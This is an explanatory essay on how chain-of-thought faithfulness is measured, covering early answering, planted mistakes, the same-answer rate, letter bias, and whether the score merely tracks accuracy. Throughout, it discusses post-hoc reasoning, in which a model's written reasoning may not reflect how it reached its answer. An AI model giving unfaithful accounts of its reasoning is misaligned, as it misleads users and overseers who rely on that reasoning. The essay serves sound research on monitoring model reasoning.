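# Does a Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Measure Only Track Task Accuracy?

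## What the measure is and why it was taken to show unfaithful reasoning

A chain of thought (CoT) is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before it gives its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed that a few worked examples in the prompt are enough to make a large model write a CoT, and that its scores on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems improve when it does. They also called a CoT "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", because a reader can see how the model might have reached its answer and where it went wrong, but said that fully describing the computations behind an answer remained an open question.

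A chain of thought is useful for understanding a model's reasoning only if the text matches what the model did. This property is usually called faithfulness, and the usual definition comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), where a faithful explanation is one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader. In their example, a judge receives a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is persuasive but does not reflect how the model arrived at the forecast, the judge may be worse off than with any other combination of plausibility and faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also wanted researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every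 explanation loses something by simplifying.

Nobody can directly compare a model's CoT with its reasoning process, so any test has to be indirect. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the CoT and checked how the answer changed. Their simplest score is the share of questions that a model answers identically with and without its CoT. They read a high share as a sign of unfaithful reasoning, and found that the largest models usually had a higher share than mid-sized ones. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the measurement on three open model families and concluded that, after correcting for models' bias toward certain answer letters, the score closely follows accuracy.

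### Reasoning that arrives after the answer

One question in the 2023 paper is about an invented people, the Huhulians. Thirty per cent of them own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The task is to find the share of all Huhulians who own at least four, and the five options include 24% (B), 4.67% (C) and 7.2% (D). In a four-sentence CoT, the model restated both percentages, multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%, and named option D. The researchers then prompted the model for its single most likely answer, and it gave D.

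The model may have used this calculation to work out its answer, or it may have in effect settled on D as soon as it processed the question and then written a plausible calculation to go with it. The second case is post-hoc reasoning, which is written after the answer is settled and so does not change it. The CoT comes before the answer in both cases, so we can't tell them apart from the order of the text. As Lanham and colleagues point out, the CoT doesn't necessarily cause the answer just because it comes first.

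Post-hoc reasoning matters to them because it removes the main reason to trust a CoT. If the model would have answered D whatever the CoT contained, then nothing ties the content of the CoT to the process that produced D, and "there is no strong reason to believe that such reasoning would be faithful". They stop short of calling the reasoning unfaithful.

### Early answering

The researchers' main test for post-hoc reasoning is early answering, which cuts the CoT short at successive points and asks the model for an answer each time. The model was an Anthropic assistant with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs people prefer. The researchers sampled 100 CoTs for every question in eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The CoTs averaged four sentences, and 89% had between three and six.

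They then cut each CoT after every sentence. The Huhulian CoT yields five versions: an empty one, the first sentence alone, the first two, the first three, and the whole. The model receives the question with each version and has to answer without writing anything further. Suppose it picks B, the 24% given in the question, until it sees the third sentence, which contains the multiplication, and then switches to D. Its answer then depends on the CoT. If it picks D with every version, including the empty one, the CoT has not changed its answer.

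Over many questions, this gives a curve showing how often the model's answer matches the one it gives after the complete CoT, plotted against how much of the CoT it has received. The curve ends at 100% by construction. A flat, high curve suggests post-hoc reasoning, while a curve that starts low and climbs late suggests reliance, meaning that the answer depends on the text of the CoT. To turn the curve into one number, Lanham and colleagues take the area between it and the 100% line and average across CoT lengths, weighting each length by how common it is. An area of zero would mean that no cut ever changed an answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper from the same group, approximates the same kind of area with a trapezoidal sum. For example, with invented match rates of 40, 40, 50,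 90 and 100% for a four-sentence CoT, the gaps below the 100% line are 60, 60, 50, 10 and 0 points. The mean gaps over the four intervals are 60, 55, 30 and 5 points, which average 37.5 points, or an area of about 0.38.

The real scores vary widely by task. AQuA, the set of algebra problems that includes the Huhulian example, has the highest area at 0.44, and ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, has the lowest at 0.02. On AQuA, the CoT changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and the match rate stayed low until the last two sentences. On ARC-Easy and the two tasks with the next-lowest areas, the CoT changed the answer less than 10% of the time.

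| Task | Content | Area, early answering | Area, adding mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA | Logic questions from a Chinese civil service examination | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU | Mostly exam questions, 57 subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag | Choice of how a text continues | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA | Factual questions that invite misconceptions | 0.11 | 0.20 |
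| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder grade-school science | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC-Easy | Easier grade-school science | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The last column comes from a companion test, in which the researchers have a language model rewrite one sentence of the CoT to include an error, let the original model continue from there, and check whether the final answer changes. In the Huhulian example, the error changed the share of owners with four or more sets from 24% to 20%. The model then computed 6%, which is not among the options, and chose C, 4.67%. (The researchers present this as picking the nearest option, though 7.2% is slightly nearer.) An answer that follows a planted error is fairly direct evidence that the model's answer depends on its CoT. The two tests rank the eight tasks in the same order, except that MMLU and HellaSwag swap places.

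Radhakrishnan and colleagues soon used both tests to compare ways of prompting a single model. A planted mistake changed 9.6% of answers after an ordinary CoT, but 33.6% when the model had split the question into subquestions and answered each in a separate context, so they counted the second method as more faithful. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) still uses step corruption, combined with an analysis of the model's internal states.

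### The same-answer rate

The score at the centre of the later dispute is a cut-down version of early answering. Keep only the first point of the curve, where the model has received 0% of the CoT, and compare that answer with the one it gives after the whole. The share of questions on which the two agree is the same-answer rate. Bentham and colleagues write it out for a model *M* and a set of questions *D*:

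$$\text{same-answer rate}(M, D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{NoCoT}(M, x) = \text{CoT}(M, x)\right]$$

NoCoT(*M*, *x*) is the answer model *M* gives to question *x* directly, and CoT(*M*, *x*) is the answer it gives after writing its reasoning. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers are identical and 0 if they differ. The formula does not include the correct answer, so a model that picks D for the Huhulians both times adds 1 to the sum, and so does a model that picks B both times.

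Lanham and colleagues adopted this shortcut to compare models of many sizes because it takes less computation. The same-answer rate needs two answers per question, while early answering needs five for a four-sentence CoT, and the mistakes test also needs new reasoning after every planted error. They justified the substitution by noting that the rate is "highly predictive" of the results of both fuller tests, including the order in which they rank the eight tasks. That is reasonable support, but it comes from comparing tasks on the 175-billion-parameter model. They did not run the fuller tests at the other sizes, so the size study relies on the shortcut predicting their results equally well in much smaller models. The shortcut also misses some changes that early answering can detect. If a model's answer starts as D, changes partway through the CoT and returns to D, the same-answer rate records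 no change.

### Larger models, less reliance

The size study used a family of proprietary Anthropic models that Ganguli, Askell and colleagues had described earlier in 2023 in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. The family has eight sizes (810 million and 1.6, 3.5, 6.4, 13, 22, 52 and 175 billion parameters), all trained as helpful assistants with RLHF. The hypothesis came from the task results, in which the model relied on its CoT most, by some margin, on AQuA and LogiQA. One possible reason was that the model could do little on those tasks without writing out its reasoning. If so, a more capable model should need its CoT less and score worse on faithfulness. Researchers call it inverse scaling when a property gets worse as models get larger.

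That is largely what Lanham and colleagues found on the eight benchmarks. On seven of them, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after the CoT more often than the 175-billion one did, and on most, the same-answer rate rose steadily between those two sizes. On six, all but AQuA and LogiQA, the 13-billion model had the lowest same-answer rate of any size, so a plot of the rate against model size is V-shaped.

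The hypothesis predicts the right arm of the V, but the left arm needs another explanation. Lanham and colleagues suspect that models below 13 billion parameters cannot yet make use of a CoT, since writing one improved their accuracy little or not at all. They report some support for this in an appendix. On four of the eight tasks, the model size that gained the most accuracy from its CoT also had the lowest same-answer rate. It is less clear why a weak model that cannot use its reasoning would repeat its answer, when it could just as well guess differently the second time. Bentham and colleagues later investigated this question.

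Benchmarks differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers added a task whose difficulty they could set directly. The models had to add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits each and write out the sum instead of choosing a letter. The researchers left out the two smallest models, which did not reliably produce a whole number. The same-answer rate rose with model size on each version of the task, with no V, and at any given size it was higher on the easier sums.

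### The case for the measure, and its stated limits

The combined argument is strong. A model that can already add 264 and 964 has little need to write out the addition. It may still do so correctly, but it would give the same sum if the text were missing or wrong, so a reader who inspects the text is inspecting something the answer didn't depend on. The same holds for a science question that a large model can answer at once. On this view, the answer depends less on the CoT as models become more capable. The addition results support this, since the rate rises both with more capable models and with easier sums. The task alone can't explain the results, because one model relied on its CoT much more than another did on the same questions.

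Reliance on the CoT would be weaker evidence of faithful reasoning if the CoT helped for some reason other than its content. Lanham and colleagues tested two such reasons on the 175-billion-parameter model. One was that the extra text might let the model do more computation, but they saw no gain in accuracy when they replaced the CoT with rows of dots. The other was that the wording might carry information human readers can't see. They had a model paraphrase the CoT, and accuracy stayed about the same on almost all tasks. So where a CoT does change an answer, its ordinary meaning is the most likely cause.

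According to the researchers, faithful reasoning seems to come from models of "a certain capability level (but no higher)" for the task. Someone who needs an explanation to act on, in medicine for example, may therefore do better with a smaller model than with the best one available, and can find the right size by measuring beforehand how much each model relies on its stated reasoning for that task. The smaller model will often make more mistakes, but the researchers saw the choice of model as a practical way to get more faithful reasoning.

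They acknowledged that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful and that other reasoning can still be unfaithful. They claimed only that reasoning that is not post-hoc has fewer ways to be unfaithful. They called their approach "defense-in-depth", in which each test is meant to rule out one kind of failure and none is conclusive proof of faithfulness. They tested only RLHF assistants, and thought that models without that training, which learn only to continue text plausibly, might rely more on their own earlier text.

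They say their key limitation was that they had no separate view of the model's internal reasoning, so they could not check whether a CoT with a low same-answer rate was more faithful than one with a high rate. They also could not tell how much weight to give each test, or whether a CoT might fail in a way that none of the tests covered.

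## The replication and its case that the score follows accuracy

The 2023 size study used one family of models that only Anthropic could run. Bentham and colleagues asked whether its pattern holds for language models in general. They wanted to know whether, in other families, the same-answer rate also rises with size once the models are capable enough, whether the rise also starts at about 13 billion parameters, and whether the size with the lowest rate depends on how hard the task is.

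The researchers wanted to include Anthropic's own models but could not. Anthropic's public interface offered only one size of Claude, and they couldn't be sure it was one of the models from 2023. Access to every size would not have been enough, because the procedure involves interrupting the model as it writes and adding a prompt to draw out its answer, which they could not do through the interface. They therefore assumed that the original results were valid for Anthropic's models and tested whether other model families behave the same way.

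### Fifteen open models

The researchers chose three model families that anyone can download and come in several sizes. They left out Mistral and MPT, two other well-known open model families, because each had too few sizes to show a trend.

- **Llama 2**, in its chat version, has 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It had RLHF training, as Anthropic's models did, which makes it the closest match.
- **FLAN-T5** has five sizes from 77 million to 11.3 billion parameters, and the researchers added the related FLAN-UL2, with 20 billion. These models learned from more than 1,800 language tasks phrased as instructions, but had no training on human preferences.
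- **Pythia DPO** has six sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Its developers tuned it on preference data from Anthropic with direct preference optimisation (DPO), an alternative to RLHF.

The researchers used the same eight benchmarks as in 2023. To get an answer, they appended "So the right answer is (" and looked only at the probabilities the model assigned to the option letters. Every model therefore produced a letter for every question, even questions it couldn't solve.

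They also rebuilt the addition task, with 2,000 problems for each level of difficulty, but reported results only for Llama 2 because they could not reliably extract answers from the smaller models in the other families.

### Where the pattern recurred

Bentham and colleagues answered yes to the first question. Averaged over the eight benchmarks in their original option order, Llama 2's same-answer rate was 59% at 7 billion parameters, 60% at 13 billion and 65% at 70 billion. On AQuA, however, the rate fell from 46% to 39%. FLAN-T5 showed no trend by itself, but the rate rose with model size when the researchers counted FLAN-UL2 as the largest model in the family. They took these results as support for the 2023 claim that only models of a certain capability, and no higher, seem to produce faithful reasoning.

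They answered no to the second question. Llama 2 has no V-shape on the multiple-choice benchmarks. Its rate rises from the smallest model, so any turning point must be below 7 billion parameters. Pythia has a V-shape, but it turns at 1 billion. In the original option order, Pythia's average rate is 98% at 70 million parameters, 24% at 1 billion and 30% at 2.8 billion.

The rise on the right side of Pythia's V is weak evidence of inverse scaling. It is only six points, and it disappears in a second set of runs, where the researchers shuffled the options once and kept that order with and without CoT. In those runs, the three largest models average 36%, 32% and 29%. Pythia models of every size also do about as well as guessing on these benchmarks, so the larger ones can't have become good enough not to need a CoT.

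The third answer was also no, but the evidence for it was weaker. If smaller models don't need their CoT on easier tasks, the rate should start to rise at a smaller size for two-digit sums than for three-digit ones. Llama 2 had its lowest rate at 13 billion parameters for both. The researchers acknowledged that they tested only three sizes, so a real difference could easily fall between them.

### Letter bias

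The behavior of the smallest Pythia model may explain the left arm of the V, the puzzling part of the 2023 results. On ARC-Easy, where most questions have four options, the 70-million-parameter model is right 26% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. Yet it gives the same answer with and without CoT on 99% of the questions.

Bentham and colleagues attribute this to letter bias, a model's tendency to pick a certain option letter whatever the option says. A shuffled-order comparison can expose this bias. It presents the options in one order without CoT and in another with it, and counts the answers as the same only if the model picks the same option, whatever its letter. Under this comparison, the rate of same answers for Pythia 70M on ARC-Easy drops from 99% to 25%. We'd expect about 25% from a model that always picks the same letter, since that letter has the same option in both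 orders about one time in four.

In a 2024 conference presentation, Bentham and colleagues used the Huhulian question to illustrate the problem. They imagined a model that answers D under both orders of the answer choices. D is the correct answer, 7.2%, in the first order, but it is 4.67% in the second.

TruthfulQA is the most striking case because the correct option is always A in the version they used. In that order, without CoT, Pythia 70M answers every question correctly, and the 160- and 410-million-parameter models get 99.9% and 97.6%. After the options are shuffled, Pythia 70M gets 26%. The 1.4-billion-parameter model gets only 0.8% right without CoT in the original order, which means it almost never picks A, so letter bias can evidently differ a lot within one model family.

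Other researchers had already found letter bias in many models. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models, including the chat versions of Llama 2. When they moved every correct MMLU answer to position A, the accuracy of an earlier 30-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 53% to 68%. When they moved them all to D, it fell to 41%. To separate the effect of the letter from that of the position, they tested GPT-3.5 Turbo with the letters in scrambled order and then with no letters. Scrambling the letters barely changed the bias, but removing them greatly reduced it, which suggests that the letter is the main cause.

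Letter bias is now much smaller in the largest models. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much MMLU accuracy varies with the position of the correct answer. Without CoT or worked examples, the gap between the best and worst positions was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, but 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking Qwen3-1.7B to think step by step cut its gap to 5.1 points. Letter bias should therefore distort the same-answer rate of a current frontier model far less than it distorts Pythia's.

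Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether letter bias also produced the left arm of the original V, and Bentham and colleagues say that the smaller Anthropic models may not have had this bias. The 2023 paper contains weak evidence that they did, since the V did not appear on the addition task, which has no letters to prefer. The evidence is weak because Lanham and colleagues left out their two smallest models on that task.

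### The normalised score

To correct for letter bias, Bentham and colleagues first measure how often a model repeats its letter when only the order of the options changes:

$$N(M, D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{NoCoT}(M, x) = \text{NoCoT}(M, \tilde{x})\right]$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is question *x* with its options shuffled. The model answers both versions without CoT, and the bracket equals 1 if it names the same letter both times. The normalised score is the same-answer rate divided by this number:

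$$\text{normalised score}(M, D) = \frac{\text{same-answer rate}(M, D)}{N(M, D)}$$

Three idealised models show how this works on questions with four options. A model that always answers D has a same-answer rate of 100% and repeats its letter 100% of the time, so its score is 1. A model that picks letters at random gives matching answers 25% of the time in both comparisons, so its score is also 1. A model that always finds the correct option has a same-answer rate of 100% but repeats its letter only when the correct option lands in the same position, about 25% of the time, so its score is 4.

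The normalised score is a ratio and can exceed 1. Normalising lowers the scores of weak models relative to those of strong ones and makes Pythia's V much shallower. The divisor tends to fall as a model gets better at finding the correct option, so accuracy affects the score through the divisor as well.

### The correlation with accuracy

Bentham and colleagues then plotted each version of the score against accuracy with CoT. Each point is one model on one benchmark. For each plot they report R², the share of the variation in one quantity explained by a straight-line fit to the other.

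| Score | R² with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same-answer rate | 0.025 |
| Normalised score | 0.740 |
| Shuffled-order comparison | 0.862 |

**Across all the models, the raw same-answer rate, which is the score Lanham and colleagues used, has almost no linear relation to accuracy.** The strong correlation, and so the "disguised accuracy" in the paper's title, applies to the score after a correction for letter bias. Without that correction, the smallest Pythia models have very high same-answer rates but accuracy no better than chance, which obscures any relation among the more capable models.

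The ARC-Easy results show both effects. In the second and third columns, the options are in the same shuffled order with and without CoT. The last two columns give the shuffled-order comparison.

| Model | Accuracy with CoT, one order | Same-answer rate, one order | Accuracy with CoT, different orders | Same-answer rate, different orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia DPO 70M | 26% | 99% | 26% | 25% |
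| Pythia DPO 410M | 25% | 84% | 29% | 26% |
| Pythia DPO 2.8B | 26% | 31% | 24% | 24% |
| Llama 2 7B | 72% | 76% | 71% | 67% |
| Llama 2 13B | 84% | 84% | 79% | 75% |
| FLAN-UL2 20B | 85% | 85% | 83% | 84% |
| Llama 2 70B | 91% | 91% | 91% | 89% |

With the answer choices in different orders, Llama 2's accuracy is 71, 79 and 91% at its three sizes, and its same-answer rate is 67, 75 and 89%, so the rate predicts accuracy quite well. For Llama 2 and FLAN-UL2, the raw rate is just as close to accuracy on this benchmark, so the link can appear without any correction in models with little letter bias.

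The score follows accuracy more closely in some cases than in others. On AQuA under different orders, Llama 2 70B got 38% of the questions right with CoT, but its same-answer rate was only 24%. The strength of the overall correlation is also partly due to the choice of models. Six of the fifteen are Pythia models, and under different orders nearly all their results lie close to chance on both measures, which fixes the lower end of the line.

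Every point in these plots is an average over hundreds or thousands of questions, so Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, describe the finding as one about whole models rather than evidence about whether a particular CoT is faithful.

### How the published version differs from the first

The often-quoted R² of 0.91 comes from the first version of the paper, which Bentham and colleagues released in February 2024 without a normalised score. In that version, R² was 0.059 when they measured the same-answer rate under a single option order and 0.912 when they shuffled the order. They also stressed that changing the order alone could lower Pythia 70M's rate by 73 percentage points.

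The shuffled-order comparison changes two things at once. Suppose a model picks "skin" as the largest human organ without CoT, and "liver" with CoT and a new option order. Either the CoT or the new order may have changed its answer, and the comparison can't separate their effects. The normalised score can, because its numerator varies only the CoT and its divisor varies only the order. In the published version, Bentham and colleagues therefore made the normalised score their main correction and moved the shuffled-order comparison to an appendix. They thanked their reviewers for feedback that led them to remove a possible confounder.

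This lowered the R² of the main result from 0.912 to 0.740. The R² for the shuffled-order comparison also fell between versions, from 0.912 to 0.862, and several of the Pythia results differ. Both corrections still show a strong link with accuracy, so the finding does not depend on which one is used.

The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) with a Reproducibility Certification. The journal gives this to papers whose main purpose is to reproduce published work and which add significant value beyond simple verification. The certification is for the replication and the added analysis, and doesn't settle what the correlation means.

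### What the researchers concluded

Bentham and colleagues call the correlation "strikingly clear" and think it shows that the measure oversimplifies faithfulness. They reject the idea that a model's CoTs are automatically less faithful than another's because the model is more accurate. Highly capable models often write CoTs that people find plausible, and Bentham and colleagues argue that if the score were right, such models would have to reason differently from people whenever they solve a task well. They also worry that a measure can change so much for Pythia 70M just because the options are reordered. They advise caution in using the rate at which answers change with a CoT to assess faithfulness.

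They suspect that something may distort the score for capable models too, as letter bias does for weak ones. They hypothesize that a capable model may hold the content of the reasoning steps in its weights and use it to answer even when it isn't asked to write the steps out. Removing the CoT would then leave the answer unchanged, even though the CoT might describe information the model did use.

They did not test this, but they proposed finding the weights that hold the content of each step, altering them, and checking whether this harms the answer more than altering random weights does. If the CoT is faithful, altering the weights for a step should do more harm. Other researchers later ran a related test by making models unlearn individual reasoning steps.

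In their presentation, Bentham and colleagues left open whether larger models write less faithful CoTs or whether current methods fail to find evidence of faithfulness in them. This position is narrower than the paper's title suggests. They showed only that this score is poor evidence that large models' CoTs are unfaithful, not that those CoTs are faithful.

### Limits of the study

The study has little data at the model sizes that matter most for inverse scaling. Only two of the fifteen models, FLAN-UL2 and Llama 2 70B, have more than 13 billion parameters, and they belong to different families. Bentham and colleagues lacked the hardware to run either at full precision, so they used quantised versions, which store each weight in fewer bits (8 for FLAN-UL2 and 4 for Llama 2 70B). They cite evidence that quantised models perform about as well as the originals, but did not check whether quantisation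 affects the same-answer rate.

Some of the FLAN-T5 results are also identical for models of different sizes. With the original option order, the 77-million and 11.3-billion-parameter models have the same three values on ARC-Challenge: 25.85% accuracy without CoT, 26.28% with it, and a same-answer rate of 64.42%. On ARC-Easy, the 77-million, 2.85-billion and 11.3-billion-parameter models all have 28.41%, 25.84% and 62.04%. The same rows appear in the first version. The researchers refer readers to the runs with a single shuffled order for the details behind their plots of scores by model size. In those runs, the corresponding values are close but not identical.

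## Whether a link with accuracy discredits the measure

The correlation that Bentham and colleagues found has two possible explanations. Higher accuracy may raise the same-answer rate by arithmetic alone, regardless of the CoT's role. Or more capable models may actually depend less on their CoTs, as Lanham and colleagues predicted, in which case a good measure of reliance should correlate with accuracy. Both are probably true to some extent, and we can roughly estimate from the published accuracies how much the arithmetic explains.

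### Why two accurate answers agree

Each benchmark question has one correct option, so if a model gets a question right without its CoT, the CoT can change the answer only by making it wrong. There are therefore few chances to observe a very accurate model relying on its reasoning.

Let *a* be a model's accuracy without CoT and *b* its accuracy with it. The model is wrong on 1 − *a* of the questions without CoT and 1 − *b* with it, so even if these errors never overlap, both answers are right, and therefore the same, on at least *a* + *b* − 1 of the questions. On ARC-Easy, Anthropic's 175-billion-parameter model was 96% accurate both ways, so its CoT could change at most about 8% of its answers. Lanham and colleagues reported that the CoT changed fewer than 10%, which follows from the accuracies alone. On OpenBookQA, the accuracies were 82% and 84%, so up to 34% of the answers could have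 changed, but again fewer than 10% did.

To estimate the agreement we'd expect, rather than the minimum, suppose that the two answers are independent and that wrong answers are spread evenly over the other options. With *k* options, both answers are right with probability *ab*. Both are wrong with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), and two wrong answers match one time in *k* − 1:

$$\text{expected agreement} = ab + \frac{(1-a)(1-b)}{k-1}$$

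Two results from Bentham and colleagues, both with the options in their original order, show how much this varies. On ARC-Easy, Llama 2 70B is 92.35% accurate without CoT and 91.80% with it. If *k* is 4, the expected agreement is 0.848 + 0.002, or about 85%, and the observed same-answer rate is 91.9%. On LogiQA, Llama 2 13B is 39.78% accurate without CoT and 34.41% with it. Its expected agreement is 0.137 + 0.132, or about 27%, and the observed rate is 51.8%.

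Judged by the raw rate, the ARC-Easy model relies on its CoT far less. But its rate is only 7 points above what its accuracy predicts, while the LogiQA model's is 25 points above. The usual way to put such gaps on one scale is to divide by the largest gap possible:

$$\text{corrected agreement} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{1 - \text{expected}}$$

A value of 0 means the answers match no more often than expected from the two accuracies, and 1 means they always match. The result is 0.46 for ARC-Easy and 0.34 for LogiQA, a modest difference of 0.12, whereas the raw rates differ by 40 points. Neither paper includes this calculation, and its assumptions are crude.

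The same arithmetic can produce a strong correlation by itself. Suppose six models have accuracies evenly spaced from 25% to 100%. Each is equally accurate with and without CoT, but its two answers to a question are otherwise unrelated. Their expected same-answer rates are 25, 28, 37, 52, 73 and 100%. A straight-line fit of these rates to accuracy has an R² of 0.92, higher than either of the corrected results in the published replication. Models that ignored their CoTs completely would have a same-answer rate of 100% at every level of accuracy, so there would be no correlation. A high R² therefore can't show that accurate models ignore their reasoning.

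### Llama 2 after a correction for accuracy

Llama 2 showed the clearest inverse scaling in the replication, so it is a good model to apply the correction to. The table shows averages over six benchmarks, excluding AQuA, which has five options, and TruthfulQA, where the number of options varies. The last three columns use the shuffled-order comparison, which removes the effect of letter bias.

| Llama 2 | Rate, original order | Expected | Corrected | Rate, different orders | Expected | Corrected |
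|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 62% | 38% | 0.39 | 54% | 37% | 0.26 |
| 13B | 66% | 44% | 0.40 | 58% | 43% | 0.27 |
| 70B | 71% | 54% | 0.39 | 68% | 54% | 0.32 |

In the original order, the raw rate rises by nine points while the corrected figure stays flat. With different orders, the corrected figure rises slightly at 70 billion parameters. It rises on four of the benchmarks, hardly changes on OpenBookQA and falls on MMLU. Part of that overall rise may be unrelated to CoT, since this comparison also changes the option order and a larger model may change its answers less when the options are reordered. Many of the 70B results come from only about 500 questions, so each of these has a sampling error of roughly 0.03 to 0.06. These results provide little evidence that larger Llama 2 models rely less on their CoTs than we would expect from their accuracy.

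It is less clear which corrected values count as high, because the formula treats all questions as equally hard. Suppose a model answers a set of four-option questions twice, knowing the answers to half of them and guessing the rest at random each time. It gets 62.5% right each time, and its two answers also match on 62.5% of the questions (the half it knows and a quarter of the rest). The formula predicts matches on only 44%, so the corrected value is 0.33, even though the guesses are unrelated.

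If a model either reliably gives the right answer or guesses in this way, its same-answer rate exactly equals its accuracy. On ARC-Easy, Llama 2's raw same-answer rate nearly matches its accuracy at all three sizes. This pattern may be the simplest explanation of why the score seems to track only accuracy.

Accuracy doesn't explain all of the matching answers, though. In the LogiQA example, both answers can be right on at most 34.4% of the questions, but they match on 51.8%. So on at least 17% of the questions, Llama 2 13B gives the same wrong answer twice. Letter bias probably accounts for some of these, but even with the options in different orders, the figure is at least 8%. The model seems to favor certain wrong options whether or not it writes out its reasoning, which we couldn't learn from its accuracy alone.

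The score and accuracy also diverge on MMLU. Without CoT, Llama 2 13B and 70B are about equally accurate, at 54% and 55%. With CoT, 13B gets 56% and 70B gets 64%. But the same-answer rate falls from 63% for 13B to 57% for 70B, and the corrected agreement falls from 0.42 to 0.27. The more accurate model changed its answer more often, apparently because its CoT was more useful. The same happens when the options are in a single shuffled order.

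The difference between tasks in the 2023 results also remains after the correction. On AQuA, the CoT changed more than 60% of the 175-billion-parameter model's answers, so its corrected agreement is below about 0.23. On OpenBookQA, its corrected agreement is above about 0.66. Accuracy alone can't produce a gap that large under this formula. A model that either knew the answer or guessed would agree with itself on only about 83% of the OpenBookQA questions, while this model did so on more than 90%. So the arithmetic undermines the comparison between sizes of Llama 2 much more than the one between these two tasks.

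### A flaw in the normalised score

The normalised score was meant to correct for letter bias, but the formula Bentham and colleagues print also changes what the score means. On four-option questions, a model with no letter bias has a divisor of about 25% however accurate it is, because whichever option it picks has about a one-in-four chance of landing on the earlier letter. Its normalised score is therefore about four times its same-answer rate.

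This is why a model that always answers D scores 1 and a model that always answers correctly scores 4, although the CoT never changes either model's answers. A model that picks D on half of the questions and chooses by the options' content on the other half has a divisor of 62.5% and scores 1.6. The score can also rank models in the wrong order. A model with no letter bias whose CoT changes half of its answers scores 2, so it counts as less faithful than the model that always answers D.

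The divisor probably adds to the link with accuracy. Bentham and colleagues report that when the answer options are reordered, larger models pick the same letter less often and the same option more often.

The divisor is somewhat ambiguous. Bentham and colleagues' presentation describes it as how often a model gives the same "answer" under different option orders, while the paper specifies the same letter. The letter reading fits the results better. If the divisor counted matching options instead, a model that always picks one letter would score 4 and a perfect model would score 1. Normalising would then raise the scores of models with strong letter bias, but it actually lowered them relative to those of capable models.

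Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters, would handle letter bias more cleanly. It has the same form as the corrected agreement above, but its expected value comes from how often the model picks each letter. A model that always picks A would be expected to agree with itself every time, so its agreement would not count. However, kappa does not correct for accuracy.

The flaw doesn't overturn the main finding, because the shuffled-order comparison has no divisor and still follows accuracy closely.

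### The case that the link is real

Lanham and colleagues predicted that their measure would be linked to accuracy, which is a good reply to the charge that it tracks only accuracy. If their hypothesis is right, greater ability causes the lower reliance on the chain of thought, and correcting for accuracy would remove part of the effect they were trying to measure. The flat line for Llama 2 therefore doesn't prove that reliance stays the same as models grow.

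The link was already visible in their own results, even without correcting for letter bias. The table below reorders the eight tasks by the 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy without CoT. A larger early-answering area means more reliance on the CoT.

| Task | Accuracy without CoT | Gain from CoT (points) | Early-answering area |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 28% | 15.3 | 0.44 |
| LogiQA | 42% | 1.0 | 0.26 |
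| TruthfulQA | 59% | 4.4 | 0.11 |
| MMLU | 68% | 3.8 | 0.12 |
| HellaSwag | 71% | −4.7 | 0.12 |
| OpenBookQA | 82% | 2.7 | 0.07 |
| ARC-Challenge | 88% | 2.3 | 0.05 |
| ARC-Easy | 96% | 0.8 | 0.02 |

Only TruthfulQA is slightly out of order. Lanham and colleagues did not fit a line to these numbers, but a linear fit gives an R² of 0.89 with accuracy without CoT and 0.77 with accuracy after CoT. These are only eight points from one model, but they make the 2024 result less surprising. The closer fit with accuracy without CoT is what we'd expect if models rely on a CoT when they need one.

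Lanham and colleagues did comment on a different comparison. They were surprised that reliance on the CoT had little to do with how much it improved accuracy. Accuracy on LogiQA barely improved, but the task ranked second for reliance. Accuracy on HellaSwag fell, but the task still showed more reliance than four tasks where accuracy improved. The researchers took this as a sign that a CoT can be faithful even when it doesn't help. The result also means that the measure doesn't just track how useful the CoT is.

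But a successful prediction is weaker support when the arithmetic alone would produce the same result. A model that answers correctly both with and without its CoT gives the same answer both times, so more accurate models tend to have higher same-answer rates. A high rate shows that a capable model can do without its CoT, but not that it ignores the CoT once it has written one.

The addition task, which Lanham and colleagues used to validate their conclusion, doesn't settle the matter either. Models write out the sum instead of choosing from a few options, which removes letter bias but ties the score more closely to accuracy. Two wrong answers will seldom match, so the same-answer rate can't go much above the models' accuracy without CoT. That accuracy is higher for larger models and easier sums, so the same-answer rate would be too, even if every model used its CoT fully whenever it had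 one.

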